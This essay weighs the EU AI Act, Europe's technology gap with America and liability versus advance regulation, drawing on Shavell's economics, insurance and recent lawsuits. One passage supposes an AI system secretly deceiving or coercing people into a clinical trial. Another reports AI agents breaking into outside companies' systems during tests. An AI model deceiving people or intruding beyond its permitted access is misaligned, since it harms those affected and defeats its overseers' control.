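For general-purpose models, the rules burden large developers more than small ones. The heaviest duties begin at 10^25 computing operations, and a company that can pay for that much training can also pay for a few safety testers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) noted that the code of practice for these models would in practice serve global giants, and called their lobbying against the AI rules a red herring. It argued that start-ups suffer more from red tape across the single market. However, the threshold catches at least one European challenger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the French company Mistral used about twice that much computing for a model it released in 2024. Mistral signed the code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused.

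### Departures and delays

Fredrik Erixon, the director of ECIPE, has kept a tally of AI companies that left Europe because of the Act. It stood at 74 in March, according to *Europe's AI overregulation* (Erixon, 2026). A contact in the German tech industry then surveyed his own network and reported 136 start-ups that had left in eighteen months. Erixon says these companies moved their development as well as their registered office, and he finds the number remarkable for a law that was not yet fully in force.

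He published no list of names and no account of how either man decided why a company had left. Founders move for money, customers and staff as well as regulation, and someone who asks around for companies driven out by the AI Act will mostly hear about companies said to have left because of it. European start-ups were moving abroad long before the Act. Draghi counted 147 companies founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, and 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to America. That count is systematic, but it doesn't show whether the AI Act drove companies out. A proper test would compare how often AI start-ups and other software start-ups left before and after 2024, and neither tally does this.

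Surveys of intentions aren't much better evidence. The German organisation appliedAI and its partners asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft law in 2022, and 16 per cent said they were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. The final text did not yet exist, and start-ups that consider such a step may not take it.

Erixon also quotes Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, who told Bloomberg that much of the company's planned €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. A named executive describing his own budget is better evidence than an anonymous count, although he was also lobbying for lighter rules. But Siemens is one of Europe's largest companies, so his remark supports the critics' claim that the rules drive innovation away while weakening their claim that the rules protect large firms.

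The evidence from product launches is clearer. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks under GDPR. Chau, in *The Costs of Europe's GDPR Regime*, compared the block to censorship in China and Iran. Google opened its chatbot Bard to some 180 countries that May but did not bring it to the EU until July, after the Irish regulator had asked for more information about privacy. The Martens Centre's *Brussels is About to Protect Citizens from Intelligence* (2024) blamed GDPR for such delays and predicted that the AI Act would make them worse. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition between large platforms.

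The AI Act was not in force when any of these things happened. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the general point that people blame the Act for delays that other digital laws caused. This defends the Act but not Europe's rules as a whole, and Norberg's complaint is about regulation in general. The delays were also fairly short, unlike the permanent loss of apps that are never developed. Italians, for example, got ChatGPT back within a month, with better privacy information.

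### How large the gap is

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has collected several measures of the gap between American and European technology companies. Forbes's 2023 list of the twenty largest technology companies had eleven American firms and three based in the EU. In January 2024, fourteen of the hundred most valuable private start-ups were European, and six of those were British.

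The gap in AI is wider. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $4.5 billion into British AI. American organisations produced 40 notable models that year, compared with 15 from China and three from all of Europe. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a huge sum for a European start-up, while Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month. As of December 2026, the strongest public models all come from American companies, and the best models with downloadable weights come from Chinese developers.

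### Bradford's explanation and Draghi's

Bradford thinks it is a mistake to blame digital regulation for this. In her view Europe's market is too fragmented, because a company that expands beyond its home country has to deal with new languages and national laws. Amazon could begin by selling English-language books to all of America, and no European bookseller had a comparable market. European start-ups can usually find early funding but have to go to American investors for later, larger rounds. Bankruptcy law punishes founders who fail, and immigration policy does too little to attract foreign talent.

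She also blames rigid labour markets. Suppose a company tries ten risky AI projects at €10 million each, and one succeeds and brings in €110 million. The company makes a profit of €10 million. If it must also pay €3 million in severance for each of the nine failures, it loses €17 million, so the projects are no longer worth trying. Norberg's hundred experiments depend on failure being cheap, and labour law may affect the cost of failure more than the AI Act does.

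Draghi takes a position between the two, blaming regulation as well as a fragmented market, a shortage of finance for growing companies and weak links between universities and business. He counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. EPICENTER's *Europe’s TechReg Paradox* (2025), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, gives similar figures. Counting laws is a crude measure of the burden, since one bad law can burden companies more than fifty harmless ones. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) supports Bradford's view and argues that weaker rights for users are unlikely to do much to help Europe catch up.

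Europe lagged in technology before its most recent digital laws, which supports Bradford's view of them. Bruegel's *‘Home-grown’ innovation has costs as well as benefits* traces European worry about technological inferiority back to the French government's Plan Calcul of the 1960s, an attempt to build a national computer industry. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, said in a speech quoted in Free Market Alternative's *Why Europe cannot grow digital giants* (2016) that European investment in digital technology had fallen from 80 per cent of the American level in 2001 to 60 per cent. Google bought DeepMind, the most promising AI company in Europe, in 2014, four years before GDPR applied.

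Thierer answers this in an essay for Technology Liberation Front (2022), arguing that the EU has been adding restrictive data rules since the mid-1990s and that GDPR was only the latest. There is good evidence that at least one of the earlier rules mattered. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker studied almost 10,000 advertising campaigns before and after European countries adopted an earlier privacy directive. Banner advertisements became about 65 per cent less effective at making people want to buy, relative to those in countries without such rules. This hurt any start-up that hoped to rely on advertising revenue, as Google and Facebook did. Data rules can't account for the Plan Calcul, which came before data protection law existed.

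Britain offers a rough comparison, because it left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, but attracted 24 times as much private AI investment in 2024. Britain was therefore far behind America relative to its size, despite being outside the AI Act. Because Britain kept GDPR, the comparison can't show whether GDPR discourages investment.

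GDPR probably hurt small firms, at least for a time, but it accounts for only a modest part of a decades-old gap. The AI Act can account for even less so far. Norberg's broader explanation holds up better than the narrower one that critics of the Act prefer, because bankruptcy, labour and immigration rules are regulation too, and he blames Sweden's lost decades on taxes and rules of every kind. He and Bradford disagree about digital regulation itself, which she thinks Europe can keep without giving up on innovation.

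People disagree more sharply about the remedies. The Regulatory Review describes European regulation as a substitute for investment in computing, data and talent, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also lists persistent underfunding among the real obstacles. Norberg would ask who is going to spend the money. He reminded Pethokoukis of Quaero, a search engine that European governments subsidised as a rival to Google and that few people remember. In Warsaw he added Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that raised about $15 billion with government support, pursued one fashionable green idea after another and went bankrupt in March 2025. Bradford's proposal for a single European capital market avoids this objection, because it would let private investors risk their own money across borders.

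## Would liability after harm work better than rules in advance?

In his interviews and lectures on innovation, Norberg doesn't work out an alternative to rules in advance, though he may have described one elsewhere. He generally favours competition and trial and error, but the feedback that corrects a company comes from its customers. A bystander hurt by a product he never bought can't punish the company by shopping elsewhere. Liability would fill this gap by making the company pay for the bystander's loss.

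Other writers say more about what they would use instead of advance rules. Adam Thierer wants AI governance to focus on outcomes and performance, according to Reason. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* notes that he would leave specific abuses to targeted laws. Verfassungsblog's *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023) explicitly recommends liability. It argues that legislators are unlikely to foresee how a general-purpose technology will develop, and that liability after harm can give companies the right incentives while they keep innovating.

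### How liability makes a firm careful

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, explains the economic idea behind liability in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Someone buys a product from OpenAI, but using it may harm a third person. Neither the buyer nor the seller bears that harm, so the price does not reflect it. If OpenAI has to compensate the victim, the harm becomes one of its costs.

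Courts can hold a company liable for harm under two rules. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by a Harvard economist, notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts mainly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

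Suppose an AI product has a 1 per cent chance of causing €500 million of harm, and a safeguard costing €2 million would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. Under strict liability, whether the firm buys the safeguard depends on how much it has to lose.

| | Expected damages without the safeguard | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that can pay in full | €5 million | €1 million | €4 million | Yes |
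| Firm with €100 million to lose | €1 million | €0.2 million | €0.8 million | No |

In both cases, the safeguard's benefit to society is twice its cost. The smaller firm turns it down because bankruptcy would spare it from paying four-fifths of the damages. The safeguard pays for itself only if a firm has at least €250 million to lose.

Negligence gives a slightly different result. If the court regards the safeguard as reasonable care, a firm that buys it escapes liability, so €200 million at stake is enough. But victims then bear the remaining 0.2 per cent risk. Because the product's price leaves out that expected €1 million of harm, the firm sells more of the product than it should.

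Negligence also requires a court to decide what reasonable care is, which is hard with a new technology. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, points out that after a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether he should have chosen a lighter car. Its author expects courts to ask only whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. Companies would then have to do little to meet the standard of reasonable care where few techniques are well established.

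### When liability beats regulation

Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know their products better than regulators do, which favours liability because it leaves safety decisions to them. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), that standard makes the safer companies spend too much on safety and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability has the advantage for a hiring tool, because the seller can compare its scores for men and women more easily than an authority can. For catastrophic misuse,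 such as a terrorist using a general-purpose model to help make a pathogen, the developer knows the model best, but intelligence services may know more about the terrorists. If a company underestimates a danger that the state knows about, the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough.

The two cases differ more in whether the company responsible could pay for the harm. An applicant rejected by a biased algorithm might lose tens of thousands of euros. Most employers could pay that, but a start-up that sold the tool to hundreds of employers might go bankrupt. A pandemic could cost far more than any company owns. If it caused €10 trillion of damage and the developer had €500 billion, the developer could pay for only 5 per cent of the damage. It would also have no financial reason to care whether the damage was €10 trillion or €20 trillion.

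The hiring tool does worst on the likelihood of a suit, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, let alone how it ranked everyone else. European law gives her little help in finding out. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin whom a German company had twice turned down, had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. But it said a court could count the company's complete refusal to give information as one sign of discrimination.

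Even a firm that can pay in full will not buy the safeguard if victims sue only one time in three, because the safeguard then saves the firm just €1.3 million. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages, in this case triple them, to make up for the cases that never reach court. But the firm must then be able to pay €1.5 billion, and courts in many European legal systems are reluctant to award more than the victim's loss.

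Victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would know they had suffered harm, but they would have to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the attacker needed its help. Courts are also often reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's deliberate crime.

Liability generally costs less to run than regulation. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) explains that regulators usually check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed. If ten of a thousand sellers of hiring software cause harm, courts would only need to examine those ten, while a regulator may have to check all thousand. This advantage disappears for the largest general-purpose models, because so few companies make them that a regulator could examine every one.

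Liability alone is therefore a poor protection against catastrophic misuse. It is more promising for hiring software, if applicants can get evidence and bring claims jointly. But in Shavell's model, unless the threat of a lawsuit is very weak, the best policy combines liability with an advance standard, set lower than would be best without liability. Norberg's side can use this result to argue for lighter duties on hiring software, but not for abolishing them.

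### Insurance and other repairs

The usual remedy for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause is compulsory insurance. Suppose the law required every developer to insure against the full €500 million. Leaving aside overheads, an insurer that checked for the safeguard would charge about €5 million without it and €1 million with it, so even the firm with €100 million would buy the safeguard. But Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make matters worse if insurers can't observe precautions. The premium would then be the same either way, and the firm would lose even the €0.8 million incentive it had to buy the safeguard before.

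Insurers know a lot about car crashes because they have paid for millions of them, but they have no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. Insurance also depends on what the law makes companies pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, emphasises this and argues that no-fault liability generally makes insurers more effective at controlling risk.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as a precedent for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. In return, the law caps their liability. But operators also need a licence to run a reactor, so the precedent supports using insurance alongside advance rules.

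A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes making companies pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster when a smaller accident shows that something much worse could easily have happened. Its example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and secretly deceives or coerces people into taking part. No court could collect the damages after an uninsurable disaster, so the company would pay while it still exists. The proposal depends on a smaller accident of this kind happening before the disaster, and on a court being able to judge how close the disaster was.

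Wider liability could also hurt the newcomers that Norberg wants to protect. Jeremy Howard, a deep learning researcher whom Simon Willison (2024) quotes, argues that makers of general-purpose models, like makers of word processors, cannot prevent every harmful use. If the law held them responsible anyway, he says, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create such tools. Howard would rather regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, which is close to what the AI Act's high-risk tier does.

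### What European law offers victims

The EU planned to have both kinds of law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue when someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. For example, job applicants who suffered discrimination by AI would have found it simpler to sue, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*.

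The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice to 6 October. The announcement came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one of the Parliament's committees had called it premature and unnecessary.

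The EU's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. If a defect causes harm, the producer is liable even if it was not at fault. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Member states must apply the directive to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

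Victims still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. Courts must also presume a defect when a product fails to meet mandatory safety requirements, for instance by lacking legally required logging. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, so its rules should help victims win lawsuits. If liability replaced the Act, victims would need another way to get that evidence.

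The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. An applicant rejected by a biased tool cannot claim compensation for the rejection under the directive and has to rely on discrimination law, with the problems of evidence that Meister faced. If a company goes bankrupt, the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate its victims.

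Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian developer about to test a first public app, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build their own software. Januschewsky also reports that, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament.

In Brussels, some politicians now treat the AI Act as a reason not to extend liability. When Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the Act already provided a full rulebook, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also considers the Act sufficient.

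The dispute revived after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The product directive suits such cases poorly because it covers products on the market and compensates only individuals. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

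### How free of advance rules is America?

The United States has no general federal law that makes companies assess an AI system before selling it, so it relies more on courts. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that those courts protect people less than America's reputation for lawsuits suggests. Under generally applicable law, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm.

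Some plaintiffs have nevertheless made progress. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge was not prepared at that stage to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

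Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells hiring software, is even closer to the example of the biased tool. Mobley, who is over 40, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system without success. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other older applicants to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Collective actions like this can make small individual losses worth suing over. But the ruling came more than two years after Mobley started his case, and it did not decide whether the software discriminated.

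American companies also face plenty of advance rules. Many AI medical devices need the Food and Drug Administration's permission before they go on sale, and California requires permits for driverless cars. Since 2023 New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. That is stricter than the AI Act, which lets the seller of a hiring tool assess its own compliance. But New York's law has been less strict in practice. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools.

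A 2025 California law also requires the largest developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The R Street Institute complains that states are replacing Thierer's approach with all-purpose frameworks and broad compliance duties. America uses both lawsuits and rules, though it still has less regulation of this kind than Europe, and its rules vary more by industry and state.

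Some members of Congress want more liability and more rules in advance. Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) that the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
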